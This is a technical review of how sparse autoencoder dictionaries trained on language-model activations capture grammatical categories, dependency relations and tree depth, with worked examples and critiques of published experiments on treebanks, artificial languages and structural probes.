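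### Separating the dictionary from the model

A probe on the model's full activations shows how much information was available to the dictionary. In the spelling experiments, no dictionary's latents did as well as such a probe. If a probe identified nouns almost perfectly and no latent came close, the activations would contain the information but the dictionary would have failed to isolate it. Even then, the model might not have a single direction for nouns, because the probe could be combining several narrower directions, such as those for people and places.

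A treebank can provide more specific evidence of absorption. If a noun latent misses 500 nouns, a researcher can group the misses by word. If absorption is the cause, the misses should be concentrated in certain words, the latent should be inactive on nearly every occurrence of those words, and another latent should be active on each word instead. If the latent misses some occurrences of most nouns, a high activation threshold is a more likely cause.

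A researcher could also check the latent's decoder direction. In the experiments with artificial data, absorption changed when the general latent was active but left its decoder direction correct, while hedging distorted both. The researcher could therefore project each activation vector onto the decoder direction instead of using the latent's activation. If the projection separates nouns from other words much better than the latent's activation does, the noun direction is probably in the dictionary, and the encoder is failing to detect it on some words.

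Full proof of absorption would require an experiment like the one on "short", which is harder to design for nouns. Chanin and colleagues could ask the model for a word's first letter and see how its answer changed. For nouns, a researcher could ask for the part of speech, but the answer might depend on information about the word that the model doesn't use in ordinary text. The method also fails in late layers. Past layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, the model has already copied the spelling information to the token where it gives its answer, so changing the original token has little effect. The same problem would probably arise at layer 30 of Llama 3 8B.

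### Nested dictionaries and the Penn Treebank test

Making a dictionary narrower reduces absorption but increases hedging. Bussmann and colleagues tried to avoid choosing a single width by nesting several dictionaries inside one another, like Matryoshka dolls. The smallest contains the first latents in the list, the next adds more, and so on. Each must reconstruct the activation vector using only its own latents.

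If the noun latent is in the smallest dictionary and the dog latent is only in a larger one, absorption increases the smallest dictionary's reconstruction error. When the noun latent is inactive on "dog", that dictionary's reconstruction lacks the noun direction, and the dog latent can't supply it. In tests on artificial data, the general latents stayed active alongside the specific ones, but reconstruction on Gemma 2 2B was slightly worse.

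But the innermost dictionary is very narrow, so it is prone to hedging. Chanin and colleagues therefore gave each level $m$ its own weight $\beta_m$ in the training objective:

$$\sum_m \beta_m \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_m \rVert^2$$

Here $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_m$ is the reconstruction from the latents in level $m$. Setting all the inner weights to 0 gives an ordinary dictionary, and setting every weight to 1 gives a standard Matryoshka dictionary. Absorption subtracts specific directions from the general latent's encoder while hedging adds them, so an intermediate weight might make the two cancel out. In artificial data with three equally common specific directions, an inner weight of 0.25 gave almost perfect latents. When the directions differed in frequency, no single weight worked for all three. The most common direction was still slightly hedged and the rarest slightly absorbed.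 Nouns differ in frequency far more than these directions did, so one weight is unlikely to suit them all.

Chanin and colleagues then trained dictionaries of this kind for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with levels of 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768 latents. The outermost level had a weight of 1, and a fixed multiplier reduced the weight at each step inward. With a multiplier of 0.75, for example, the innermost level had a weight of about 0.32. They trained ten dictionaries for each multiplier.

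In one test, they looked for the best single latent for each of their seven Penn Treebank tags (TO, IN, DT, CC, NNS, PRP and POS). They expected the innermost levels to learn these general categories, and they expected the categories to be strongly affected by both absorption and hedging.

A dictionary trained with a multiplier of about 0.75 did better than either an ordinary or a standard Matryoshka dictionary on sparse probing, on splitting, and on a test of whether different concepts have separate latents. However, the sparse probing result also covers tasks unrelated to grammar. The paper shows the part-of-speech scores only as a curve and does not discuss them separately, so it gives no figure for how much the weighting helps with grammar.

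The choice of tags also limits what the scores can show. Only one of the seven, plural nouns, is an open class. For the others, a general latent with a hole can easily get the same k = 1 probe scores as a latent for one word. In the earlier example, where "the" made up half of the determiners, a determiner latent that was inactive only on "the" would have the same precision and recall as the latent for "the". Reporting recall for each word would distinguish them and show whether the nested training had filled the hole.

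### Dictionaries with slowly varying latents

Bhalla and colleagues divide the dictionary by how quickly its latents change from token to token. They assume that meaning stays fairly constant across neighbouring words while grammar changes quickly. In their temporal autoencoders, a fifth of the latents are trained to vary slowly, and the rest are unconstrained. As in a two-level Matryoshka dictionary, the slow latents have to reconstruct the activation vector on their own, and the others add what is missing.

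An extra term in the training objective makes the slow latents change gradually. Let $\mathbf{a}_i$ be the activations of the slow latents at a token of text $i$, let $\mathbf{b}_i$ be their activations at the token before it, and let $s$ be the cosine similarity between two vectors, which is highest when they point the same way. For a batch of $N$ texts, half of this term is equal to

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \log \sum_j e^{\,s(\mathbf{a}_i, \mathbf{b}_j) - s(\mathbf{a}_i, \mathbf{b}_i)}$$

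and the other half has the roles of the two tokens reversed. The term is small when the slow latents at a token resemble those at the previous token of the same text more than those in other texts. The comparison with other texts is needed because slow latents that never changed would otherwise satisfy the requirement.

A latent for nouns should fit poorly among the slow latents, because few nouns have another noun next to them. Bhalla and colleagues tested this with spaCy's part-of-speech tags. Probes on the fast latents alone recover the tags. However, the researchers report in an appendix that the information is spread equally between the fast and slow latents, although their main text emphasises that the fast latents capture syntax. They attribute the equal spread to the nested training, since the slow latents could not rebuild the activation vector well without information about the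 current word. In an ordinary Matryoshka dictionary with the same split, most of the part-of-speech information is in the first fifth of the latents. The temporal term therefore makes more of it available in the fast latents without removing it from the slow ones.

They also varied the design, using Pythia 160M and probes with k = 5. The table gives the change in accuracy relative to the standard temporal autoencoder. "Topic" means the subject of an exam question, and "context" means which question a token came from.

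| Change to the design | Topic | Context | Part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the latents are slow | +0.02 | +0.09 | −0.08 |
| A tenth of the latents are slow | −0.01 | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| Comparison with a random earlier token instead of the previous one | −0.02 | +0.11 | −0.10 |
| Simple penalty on change, with no comparison between texts | −0.07 | −0.10 | +0.01 |

The two large drops show that the training objective can change how well a few latents predict part of speech, even though the language model stays the same. The dictionary may still contain the information, but with half of the latents slow, it may be spread over more of them, so that five no longer suffice. A probe on all the latents would show whether the information was lost or only spread out. The table does not report variation between training runs, so the changes of 0.01 may be noise.

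Slowing some latents did not reduce absorption. On the first-letter test, the temporal autoencoder had an absorption rate of 0.28, against 0.25 for a Matryoshka dictionary, a small difference given the spread of about 0.16 in each. In the appendix's table, the temporal version has slightly more split latents, 2.19 against 1.96, although it is described in the appendix's text as having fewer.

### Whether part of speech can stand in for syntax

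Bhalla and colleagues call the tags a proxy for syntactic content, but the proxy is weak because a probe can predict most tags just by recognising words.

The tags also don't capture the parts of syntax that change slowly. In "The guests drink after the host pours a drink", the tag changes with every word, but the last six words form a single subordinate clause. A latent for "inside a subordinate clause" would switch on at "after" and stay on until the end. This latent would be syntactic, and the temporal term would favour putting it among the slow ones. It would barely affect the score of a probe for part-of-speech tags, and it might raise the score for context if some exam questions contained long subordinate clauses and others didn't.

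The experiments therefore support a claim about word classes, but they don't show whether slow latents represent meaning rather than syntax. Testing that would require labels for clauses and for relations between words.

### Dictionaries with an explicit hierarchy

A more recent design, presented in *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026), assigns specific latents to general ones and allows a specific latent to be active only if its general latent is active too. If the dog latent were assigned to the noun latent, the noun latent would have to be active whenever the dog latent was, which rules out this form of absorption. In tests on GPT-2 Small, the design did about as well as Matryoshka dictionaries on splitting and absorption, and better when the dictionary was small.

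The rule can reduce recall. If the noun latent misses an unusual noun, every latent assigned to it must also stay inactive, so one error can remove several correct activations. The rule also does not guarantee that the hierarchy makes sense, because during training the method moves unused latents to general latents that are often active or that reconstruct poorly, without considering what either latent represents.

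Cao and colleagues show that the usual test for a hierarchy between latents can easily give false positives. They found a latent for words about time, such as "today" and "morning", that was active whenever a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" was active. By the usual test, the political latent was a special case of the time latent, but the time latent's activations on political words were weak and had nothing to do with time. A latent with no clear meaning, active on a fifth of all tokens, also counted as the general version of many others. To exclude such pairs, Cao and colleagues also require both latents to point towards the specific concept's direction, which they estimate with a probe.

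None of their main experiments uses grammatical labels, although a treebank would suit this problem well. If a latent that seems to be the general version of "dog", "table" and "idea" stands for nouns, it should have high precision on words tagged as nouns. If it is instead active on a fifth of all tokens regardless of part of speech, its precision would be close to the share of nouns in the text.

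## Dependency relations and depth in the tree

A part-of-speech tag describes one word, and a latent has one activation on each token, so the two are easy to compare. A dependency relation links two words, and depth is a number that depends on a whole chain of links. Scoring a latent against either one requires first converting the relation or depth into a label for single words, which loses information.

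No published study seems to have scored a dictionary's latents against dependency relations or tree depth across a treebank. Bondielli and colleagues list dependency relations as future work. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviews 138 studies, and the linguistic ones it discusses cover topics such as language identity, tense, and contrasts between Chinese and English. In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, Hanna and Mueller (2024) found latents that seem to respond to subjects and objects, but labelled these latents by hand from examples. The other evidence comes from artificial languages, sentences built on a single template, and probes that use the whole activation vector.

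### Turning a relation into a word label

The simplest conversion labels each word with the relation that links it to its head. In "The guests drink after the host pours a drink", "guests" and "host" are labeled *nsubj* and the final "drink" is labeled *obj*. Each word then has one label, just as it has one part-of-speech tag.

This conversion discards each word's head. The labels show that the sentence has two subjects, but not which verb each belongs to. If "host" were the subject of the verb "drink" and "guests" the subject of "pours", every word would keep the same label. So even a latent that matched *nsubj* perfectly would not show who drinks and who pours. DepProbe, a simple parser described in *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks* (2023), needs two matrices to work out the heads, one to predict each word's relation and another to predict how far apart any two words are in the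 tree.

The label can also go on the head. For example, verbs can be labeled by whether they have an object, as "pours" does and the verb "drink" does not. But English objects usually follow their verbs, so a left-to-right model computes its activations at the verb before it processes the object. A latent that matched this label could then only reflect whether the verb usually takes an object, or whether the earlier text makes one likely.

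A dependent's label can also depend on later words. In "The host pours a drink", "host" is a subject with a depth of 1. In "The host's sister pours a drink", it is a possessive modifier of "sister" with a depth of 2. If the tokenizer splits off the "'s", a left-to-right model has identical activations at "host" in both sentences, so no latent can match both labels. A subject latent could miss some subjects for this reason alone, but an object latent is less affected because the verb usually comes before the object.

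Many relations also add little to the part-of-speech tags. In the example sentence, the three words labelled *det* are the three determiners, and the only word labelled *mark* is the only subordinating conjunction. A latent that matches *det* is hardly better evidence of syntax than one that matches the determiner tag. The informative relations divide up a single part of speech. For example, a noun can be a subject, an object, a modifier of another noun, or a vocative (a form of address). *Counting trees* (2025) describes the vocative as one of the relations useful for annotating speech.

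In the example, a latent for nouns would look like a fairly good subject latent. It would be active on three words, two of them subjects, so its precision for *nsubj* would be 2/3 and its recall 1. Latents for "he", "she" and "they" would also match the label without representing any relation, because these pronouns are nearly always subjects. "You" and "it" are better test words because they have the same form as subjects and as objects.

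### Turning depth into a target

A dictionary could represent depth in several ways. The table shows the activation of three imaginary latents on words at each depth.

| Latent | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One value (depth 2 only) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Threshold (depth 2 or more) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Strength (rises with depth) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

All three latents carry information about depth, but only the one-value latent matches the label "depth 2". Recording only whether a latent is active loses the most information for the strength latent. Its activation gives the exact depth, but it would look like a latent for non-roots because it is active on every word except the root.

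The encoder makes some of these codes more likely than others. Suppose a model represents depth $d$ along one direction, with deeper words further along it. A ReLU latent that reads this direction has the activation

$$f = \max(0,\; w\,d + b)$$

where $w$ and $b$ are fixed numbers. As depth increases, this can only rise or only fall. It can be active from depth 2 upwards, but not at depth 2 while inactive at depths 1 and 3. A one-value latent for a middle depth would need the model to give that depth a direction of its own. (In a TopK autoencoder, competition from other latents could also switch it off at greater depths.) Thresholds are therefore at least as plausible as single values, and a researcher who searches only for single values may pick the wrong latent.

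In the example sentence, six of the nine words have a depth of 2 or more: "The", "after", "the", "host", "a" and the final "drink". Only "the" and "a" have a depth of 3. The table gives two latents' scores against the label "depth 3".

| Latent | Active on | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 2 or more | 6 words | 2/6 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Determiners | 3 words | 2/3 | 1 | 0.80 |

The determiner latent scores highest, although it has nothing to do with depth. Scoring each latent against "depth 1 or more", "depth 2 or more" and so on would give the true depth latent a perfect score at the right threshold. Correlating activations with depth would also credit a strength latent. The determiner latent would still remain a candidate under either method, because every word that activates it has a depth of at least 2.

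### Controlling for tag and position

Determiners do well because each is one link deeper than its noun. Other tags are also tied to particular depths. For example, UD attaches a sentence's final full stop to the root, so a latent for full stops would have very high precision for "depth 1".

Comparing only words with the same tag removes this advantage. Among the three nouns in the example, "guests" has a depth of 1 and the other two have a depth of 2. The true depth latent is active only on those two, so its AUC for "depth 2 or more" is 1. The determiner latent is inactive on all three nouns, so its AUC is 0.5, which is chance. Comparing the determiners with each other can't distinguish the two latents because they all have a depth of at least 2.

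Position causes a similar problem, because English tends to add clauses and modifiers to the right, which makes later words deeper on average. In the example, a latent that is active from the fourth word of a sentence onwards would be active on six words. Five of them have a depth of 2 or more, and the only such word it misses is the opening "The", so its precision and recall are both 5/6. Among the nouns, it is active on "host" and the final "drink" but not on "guests", so its AUC is perfect even after controlling for the tag. Latents that respond to position exist, such as the first-token latents that Bondielli and colleagues found.

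A fair test therefore compares words that have the same tag and position but different depths. "Guests" is the second word, a noun and a subject in both "The guests drink" and "If guests drink, the host pours", but its depth is 1 in the first sentence and 2 in the second. "If" comes before "guests", so a left-to-right model has the information it needs to distinguish the two depths. The test needs many kinds of construction, since a latent for words that follow "if" would also pass on this pair.

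Dependency relations need the same controls, but these are hard to apply in English because word order is the main sign of a noun's role. A latent for the first noun in a sentence would match a large share of subjects. It would be active on "guests" but not on "host", the subject of a later clause, so later clauses are a useful check, as are inverted sentences such as "Here comes the host". Lamsiyah and colleagues add that a grammatical latent should track the same grammatical contrast when the words change. For example, a subject latent should still be active if "actors" replaces "guests".

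### Artificial languages with known depth

Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by training models on invented languages. In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on three languages generated by fixed rules, so the rules determined each token's part of speech or depth, rather than an annotator's judgement.

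Dyck-2 consists of strings of correctly matched round and square brackets, such as "([])()". The depth of a token is the number of brackets still open at that point. In a treebank, depth is instead the number of links from a word to the root. Bracket depth is easier for a left-to-right model to compute because it never depends on later tokens.

Expr consists of arithmetic expressions in which each operator comes before the one, two or three expressions it applies to. A reader can tell when an expression is complete by counting how many more expressions are needed. The count starts at 1, and each token adds the number of expressions it requires, minus one. For the sequence of a two-place operator, a one-place operator, 3 and 7, the count goes to 2, 2, 1 and 0.

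The third language is a fragment of English with ten words for each of six parts of speech:

$$S \to NP\;\,VP$$

$$NP \to Pro \;\mid\; N \;\mid\; Adj\;\,N \;\mid\; NP\;\,Conj\;\,NP$$

$$VP \to V \;\mid\; V\;\,NP \;\mid\; VP\;\,Adv \;\mid\; VP\;\,Conj\;\,VP$$

A sentence (S) is a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase. A noun phrase can be a pronoun, a noun with or without an adjective, or two noun phrases joined by a conjunction. A verb phrase contains a verb and sometimes an object, an adverb or a second verb phrase. The language has no determiners, agreement or relative clauses.

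The transformers had two layers and activation vectors with 128 entries, and over 99% of the strings they generated were valid. Menon and colleagues trained dictionaries of 128 to 1,024 latents on the output of the first layer. They examined the latents by hand, wrote a description of each, and measured how well the description correlated with the latent's activation.

| Language | Description of the latent | Correlation |
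|---|---|---|
| English | Adverbs | 0.999 |
| English | Adjectives | 0.985 |
| English | Verbs | 0.964 |
| English | Conjunctions | 0.932 |
| Expr | Last token | 0.984 |
| Expr | Exactly one more expression needed | 0.972 |
| Dyck-2 | No open brackets of one type | 0.925 |
| Dyck-2 | Depth of 11 or more | 0.924 |

The depth latent responds to a depth threshold, in a setting where the average depth was 8.3. A search for latents that each match one exact depth would have underrated it. The Expr latent could also be a threshold, but in the opposite direction. It appears to fire when the counter is exactly 1, which is almost the same as "below 2" because the counter reaches 0 only on the last token.

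Some Dyck-2 latents come closer to representing a relation. They are active on both brackets in a matching pair, and their activation at the opening bracket determines their activation at the closing one. A single latent can thus link two tokens through its activation strength, which a yes-or-no score would discard. A treebank would allow a similar check on real text. If a latent's activation at a noun predicted its activation at that noun's own verb much better than at other verbs, the latent might be marking the link between them. Most of the bracket-matching latents worked at low depths, so a similar latent for syntax might miss deeply nested words.

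The English results are less informative about syntax. A list of ten words is enough to identify each part of speech, so the high correlations do not require context. The adjective latent does pass one of the controls, since it is active on adjectives at any position. The grammar also has subjects and objects, because a noun phrase comes either before the verb phrase or inside it, but Menon and colleagues report no latents for these roles. They mention latents for every part of speech but list no correlations for nouns and pronouns, the only two that can be subjects or objects. A simple extension would be to check whether there are separate noun latents for subjects and objects.

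How the dictionary was trained strongly affected whether such latents appeared. To test this, Menon and colleagues replaced the model's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions and measured the percentage of generated strings that were still valid. The figures are averages over several dictionary sizes and sparsity levels.

| Type of dictionary | Dyck-2 | Expr | English |
|---|---|---|---|
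| TopK, no normalisation | 49.3 | 99.9 | 92.5 |
| TopK, normalised inputs | 50.0 | 99.8 | 80.8 |
| TopK, normalised inputs and decoder directions, learned offset | 3.5 | 69.1 | 50.1 |
| TopK, normalised inputs and reconstructions | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Sparsity penalty, best of the same four settings | 0.0 | 33.3 | 1.1 |

The language model is the same within each column. Someone who tried only the fourth kind of dictionary might have concluded that the Expr model had no counter. Menon and colleagues also report that dictionaries with a sparsity penalty consistently failed to produce interpretable latents, although the last-token latent they list comes from such a dictionary.

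The successful dictionaries were also not very sparse. Most of the listed latents come from dictionaries that allowed 128 active latents per token, the same as the number of entries in the activation vector. In principle, 128 latents can rebuild any such vector exactly, so training pushed these dictionaries much less toward splitting or absorbing categories than it would push a dictionary for a large language model.

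A high correlation also did not mean that a latent affected the output. When Menon and colleagues fixed the adjective latent or the Expr counter latent at various values, the models' behaviour did not change. They then added a training term that rewarded latents for influencing the output in a predictable way. This produced effective latents for adjectives, verbs and adverbs, but not for nouns, pronouns or conjunctions. Their explanation is that, in this grammar, the same words can always follow an adjective, while the words that can follow a noun depend on whether it is a subject or an object. The model has to use attention to determine the noun's role, and the new term favoured latents whose effects did not pass through attention.

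### Words bound to roles

A dictionary reconstructs an activation vector as a sum of directions, but a simple sum can fail to show which word has which role. If a model represented a whole sentence by adding one direction each for "actor", "chef", "subject" and "object", then "the actor will see the chef" and "the chef will see the actor" would have the same vector.

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, propose that models solve this problem by binding each word to its role. They use an older formalism, the tensor product representation, in which a word is a "filler" with a vector $\mathbf{f}$ and its role has a vector $\mathbf{r}$. Multiplying every entry of one by every entry of the other gives a matrix, and the sentence is the sum of these matrices:

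$$\sum_i \mathbf{f}_i\,\mathbf{r}_i^{\top}$$

For a small example, let "actor" be (1, 0) and "chef" (0, 1), and let the subject role be (1, 0) and the object role (0, 1). The two sentences, leaving out the verb, become

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The first column of each matrix is the subject's vector, "actor" in the first sentence and "chef" in the second. More generally, multiplying the matrix by a suitable vector for a role recovers the word in that role. Another linear map fitted to data then turns the matrix into a vector in the model's activation space.

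Zhang and McCoy tested this account on 29,645 sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", made from 77 occupations and five verbs. They used the single vector that each of three embedding models produces for a sentence, and the last layer's activation vector at the full stop in three language models. The fitted representation accounted for at least 90% of the variance in the embedding models' vectors and 64% to 74% in the language models' vectors. For the embedding models, they also withheld seven nouns from subject position and seven others from object position during fitting. The representation still accounted for 95% of the variance on sentences with the withheld combinations, compared with 97% on other new sentences. This suggests that the embedding models combine words and roles systematically.

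They then trained sparse autoencoders on the same vectors and compared the latents with 159 word-in-role labels: 77 subjects, such as "actor as subject", 77 objects and five verbs. They measured quality by the AUC for predicting a label from a latent's full activation, which is the probability that the latent is more active on a random sentence with the label than on one without it. Chance is 50%. The supervised autoencoders had an extra training term that assigned each latent to one of the labels.

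| Model | Ordinary TopK | Supervised |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT (embedding) | 72.5% | 99.99% |
| EmbeddingGemma (embedding) | 92.6% | 97.3% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B (embedding) | 80.8% | 99.4% |
| Qwen3-8B (language) | 94.1% | 99.8% |
| OLMo2-13B (language) | 94.0% | 99.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B (language) | 97.9% | 99.5% |

The supervised scores show that a dictionary can separate the labels if it is trained with them. Only the ordinary scores show what a dictionary learns without the labels, and they are less impressive than they look because each occupation is the subject of only one sentence in 77. A latent active on all of those sentences and on 4% of the others would have a quality of 98% but a precision of only 0.25.

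The scores are also averages over latents rather than labels. Zhang and McCoy gave each ordinary latent the label it matched best on the training sentences and then scored it on the test sentences, so several latents could share a label and some labels could have no latent. Part of the gap between the embedding and language models may come from how they picked the dictionaries. For the language models, they chose the dictionary with the highest quality on validation sentences, while for the embedding models they chose one with a good balance of sparsity and reconstruction.

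The template also fixes the subject as the second word and the object as the sixth, so "actor as subject" can't be distinguished from "actor as second word". Adding passive sentences such as "the chef will be seen by the actor" would help separate grammatical role from position, and from who does what to whom.

These experiments could not have found a single latent for subjects, because each vector summarises a whole sentence and every sentence has a subject. Such a latent would have been active on all of them. But the account has a consequence for latents at individual words. Suppose the activation vector at a word contains that word bound to its role, and a latent reads it with a vector **g** for the filler and a vector **u** for the role. Its activation before the ReLU is

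$$(\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{f})\,(\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{r})$$

We can choose the role vector **u** so that the second factor is 1 for subjects and 0 for every other role. The first factor still depends on the word, so the latent is active on all subjects only if **g** gives a positive result for every filler. This requires the fillers to have some component in common.

Nouns may well share a component, which would produce a latent for "noun as subject" that is more active on some nouns than on others and possibly inactive on pronouns. If the words filling a role had nothing in common, the dictionary would need separate latents for different groups of words in each role, such as people as subjects and physical objects as subjects. At the extreme, it would need one for every word in every role, or 22,740 latents for the 5,685 different nouns in GUM and only four roles. A model may therefore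 represent subjects systematically even if recall for *nsubj* is low, because the regularity may be in how words and roles combine rather than in any one direction.

### Probes that compare two words

The best evidence that language models represent dependency trees comes from probes that look at words in pairs. Hewitt and Manning introduced the structural probe in 2019. It applies a matrix $B$ to the activation vectors of two words, $\mathbf{h}_i$ and $\mathbf{h}_j$, and measures the squared distance between the results:

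$$\lVert B(\mathbf{h}_i - \mathbf{h}_j)\rVert^2$$

Training adjusts $B$ until this distance is close to the number of links between the words in the tree. In the example sentence, "guests" and "host" are three links apart, through the verbs "drink" and "pours". To predict a tree for a new sentence, the probe connects all the words with the set of links that has the smallest total distance. The usual score is the share of the correct links that it recovers. A later extension, the polar probe, also uses the angle between words to predict the type and direction of each relation.

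A latent can't measure the distance between two words as a structural probe does, because it reads one activation vector at a time. The probe might place "guests" close to the verb "drink" and far from "pours" even if no fixed direction represents "subject". A word's depth is its distance from the root of the tree, so the probe can recover it by comparing the word with the root. A latent can match depth only if the model also records it at the word itself. The success of structural probes is therefore only weak evidence that a dictionary will contain latents for relations or depth.

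These probes also have weaknesses that a treebank test of latents might share. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, trained structural and polar probes on an English UD treebank, using activations from Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and BERT-large. Accuracy fell as the two linked words got further apart in the sentence and as depth increased. At a depth of 10, the probes did about as well as plain distances between the model's activation vectors, which require no training. The predictability of the words had little effect.

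A test with 80,000 sentences, built to separate distance from depth, measured whether the probes linked each subject to its verb. Adverbs between the two, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", lowered accuracy by about 0.4 once the distance reached three words. In "The cat believes that the fox expects that the mouse moves", every subject is next to its verb but the later ones are deeper, and accuracy fell with depth, though it partly recovered at the end. In "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves", the deepest subject is the closest to its verb, and accuracy rose with depth. Distance in the sentence therefore seems to matter more than depth.

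A nearby noun could also cause errors in the probes' output. In sentences like "The mouse by the cat moves", the polar probe was wrong more often than right, often linking "cat" to "moves". It did worse when both nouns agreed with the verb in number. A probe that handled relations independently of the surrounding words would make fewer of these errors.

Accuracy also varies greatly between relations. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* scored each relation separately in five models. The probes did best on relations involving fixed expressions and closed classes, such as passive auxiliaries, and worst on those that link two clauses, such as the link between "pours" and "drink" in the example. They did better on objects than on subjects. Most of the variation follows from how far apart the linked words are and how diverse the heads are. Frequency does not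 explain the pattern, since adverbial clauses are about as common as passive auxiliaries.

Latents may well show a similar pattern, with good matches for relations that involve a few fixed words and poor ones for links between clauses. But the good matches would be the least interesting, since a detector for those words could produce them. A study of latents should report a score for each relation, and group the results for objects and other dependents that follow their heads by distance from the head.

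When a latent does badly on deep or distant words, the dictionary may be at fault, but there are other possible causes. Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest three possible reasons why their probes did badly: most links in the training data join neighbouring words, the models may represent syntax in a way that no linear probe can recover, and the models may get some of the syntax wrong. Applying an already trained structural probe to a dictionary's reconstructions would help narrow down the cause. If the probe recovered far fewer links from the reconstructions than from the original activations, the dictionary would have lost information about the tree. If it recovered almost as many, but no latent matched a relation or a depth, the information would still be there, spread across combinations of latents.

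## Words whose grammatical role depends on context

Words such as "drink" and "after" change part of speech from sentence to sentence. A latent can fail to match their tags for three different reasons.

| Cause | Example | Does the text up to the word settle the label? | Is one label clearly right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One form with two tags | "drink" in "the guests drink" and "pours a drink" | usually | yes |
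| A label that depends on later words | "after" in "after the meal" and "after the host pours" | no | yes |
| A category with blurred edges | "dinner" in "the dinner guests" | partly | only by convention |

A latent that responds the same way to both uses of "drink" misses a distinction that the model had enough information to make, but one that does so for "after" may be doing as well as any latent could. For "dinner", a disagreement between the latent and the treebank may only reflect different boundaries between nouns and adjectives.

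### One form with two tags

Bondielli and colleagues give no counts for words like "drink", on which their noun and verb latents overlap. A rough calculation is possible for subordinating conjunctions, because Universal Dependencies publishes counts for the words most often given this tag in GUM.

| Word | Subordinating conjunction | Any other tag |
|---|---|---|
| that | 1,152 | 2,260 |
| if | 597 | 20 |
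| as | 412 | 910 |
| because | 316 | 35 |
| for | 167 | 1,665 |
| of | 149 | 6,241 |
| by | 129 | 811 |
| while | 129 | 20 |
| in | 105 | 4,150 |
| after | 93 | 141 |

GUM has 4,272 subordinating conjunctions. At least 2,207 of them are words such as "that" and "as", which more often have a different tag. Guessing each word's usual tag would therefore find fewer than half of the conjunctions. The classifier that Bondielli and colleagues trained on 498 latents found 86% of them, with a precision of 0.66.

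Word detectors, which ignore context, could not have done this well. To find 86% of the conjunctions, a word detector would have to label every "that" a conjunction, because all the other words together account for only 73%. This alone would cause 2,260 errors. The best word detector would accept every word on the list except "for", "of", "by" and "in". Its recall would be 0.87, but its precision would be at most 0.52, even if the 41 rarer conjunctions never had another tag.

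The latents therefore seem to carry some information about context. Part of the gap between 0.52 and 0.66 may come from overfitting, since the published figures appear to be computed on the classifier's training text. The information also need not correspond closely to a grammatical category, since a latent for "that" after verbs like "said" would help the classifier a great deal without representing conjunctions in general.

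Automatic tags for words like these can be wrong more often than right. *Throwing fuel on the embers* (2016) examines the phrase "going to work" in the British National Corpus, where "work" can be a noun (going to the workplace) or a verb (intending to work). Of 278 examples, 274 are clear in context. The corpus tags 78 of the 88 nouns correctly, but only 29 of the 186 verbs. If every wrong tag swaps noun and verb, a latent active on exactly the 88 real nouns would have a recall of 0.33 and an F1 of 0.48 when scored against the corpus's noun tags.

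### Labels that depend on later words

An annotator reads the whole sentence before choosing a tag, but a left-to-right model has only the text so far. The text "The guests drink after" could continue with "the meal", which would make "after" a preposition, or with "the host pours", which would make it a subordinating conjunction. Both continuations start with "the", so the tag is still ambiguous after the next word.

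Take 100 texts that begin with exactly these four words, and let "after" be a preposition in 60 of them and a conjunction in 40. This is close to its real division in GUM, where it is a preposition 139 times and a conjunction 93 times. The model's activations at "after" are identical in all 100 texts, so a latent is active on all of them or on none. If it is active on all of them, its F1 for prepositions is

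$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 60}{2 \times 60 + 40 + 0} = 0.75$$

A latent that is active on none of the word's occurrences has an F1 of zero. No latent can have an F1 above 0.75, however good the model or the dictionary is. For conjunctions, the same calculation gives a ceiling of 0.57. The AUC is 0.5 for both tags, because nothing in the activations separates the two uses. The same limits apply to a group of latents and to a probe on the full activation vector.

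The latent active on every "after" reaches both ceilings, so choosing latents by F1 would favour this word detector, even if another latent gave useful evidence about prepositions in other contexts.

Real text is more varied than this example, and earlier words often give clues. The linear probe on Llama 3 8B's layer 30 was 92% accurate on GUM without access to later words. Missing later context can therefore account for errors on at most 8% of tokens, and probably fewer. *Indicatements that character language models learn English morpho-syntactic units and regularities* (2018) reports a lower accuracy, 87.06%, for a tagger that used a left-to-right character model. The paper attributes the gap between this tagger and the best ones to the missing later text, but Llama's higher score suggests that using a weaker model also contributed.

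Words whose role depends on context can affect accuracy on a rare tag much more than overall accuracy. Subordinating conjunctions make up under 2% of GUM, and whether a word gets this tag depends almost entirely on what comes next. Under the English guidelines in Universal Dependencies' *SCONJ*, "since" and "before" are subordinating conjunctions when they introduce a clause, but not when they introduce a noun phrase. In EWT, another English treebank, 99% of the words with this tag also have the relation *mark*, according to Universal Dependencies.

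Missing later context may also help explain why the classifier's precision for these conjunctions is much lower than its recall. GUM's training text has almost six times as many prepositions as subordinating conjunctions. If the classifier gave every tag equal total weight, as the single-tag probes did, it would label "after" a conjunction unless the earlier text made a preposition at least 85% likely. It would then find most conjunctions but also mislabel many prepositions as conjunctions.

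Other annotation schemes avoid the problem. Penn's IN tag covers both uses, and Xposition's *what counts as an adposition* includes "before" whether it appears before a noun phrase, before a clause or on its own. A latent active on all 100 examples of "after" would match either label perfectly. Bondielli and colleagues could measure how much the distinction between the two tags matters by merging them in GUM and repeating their analysis.

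### Categories with blurred edges

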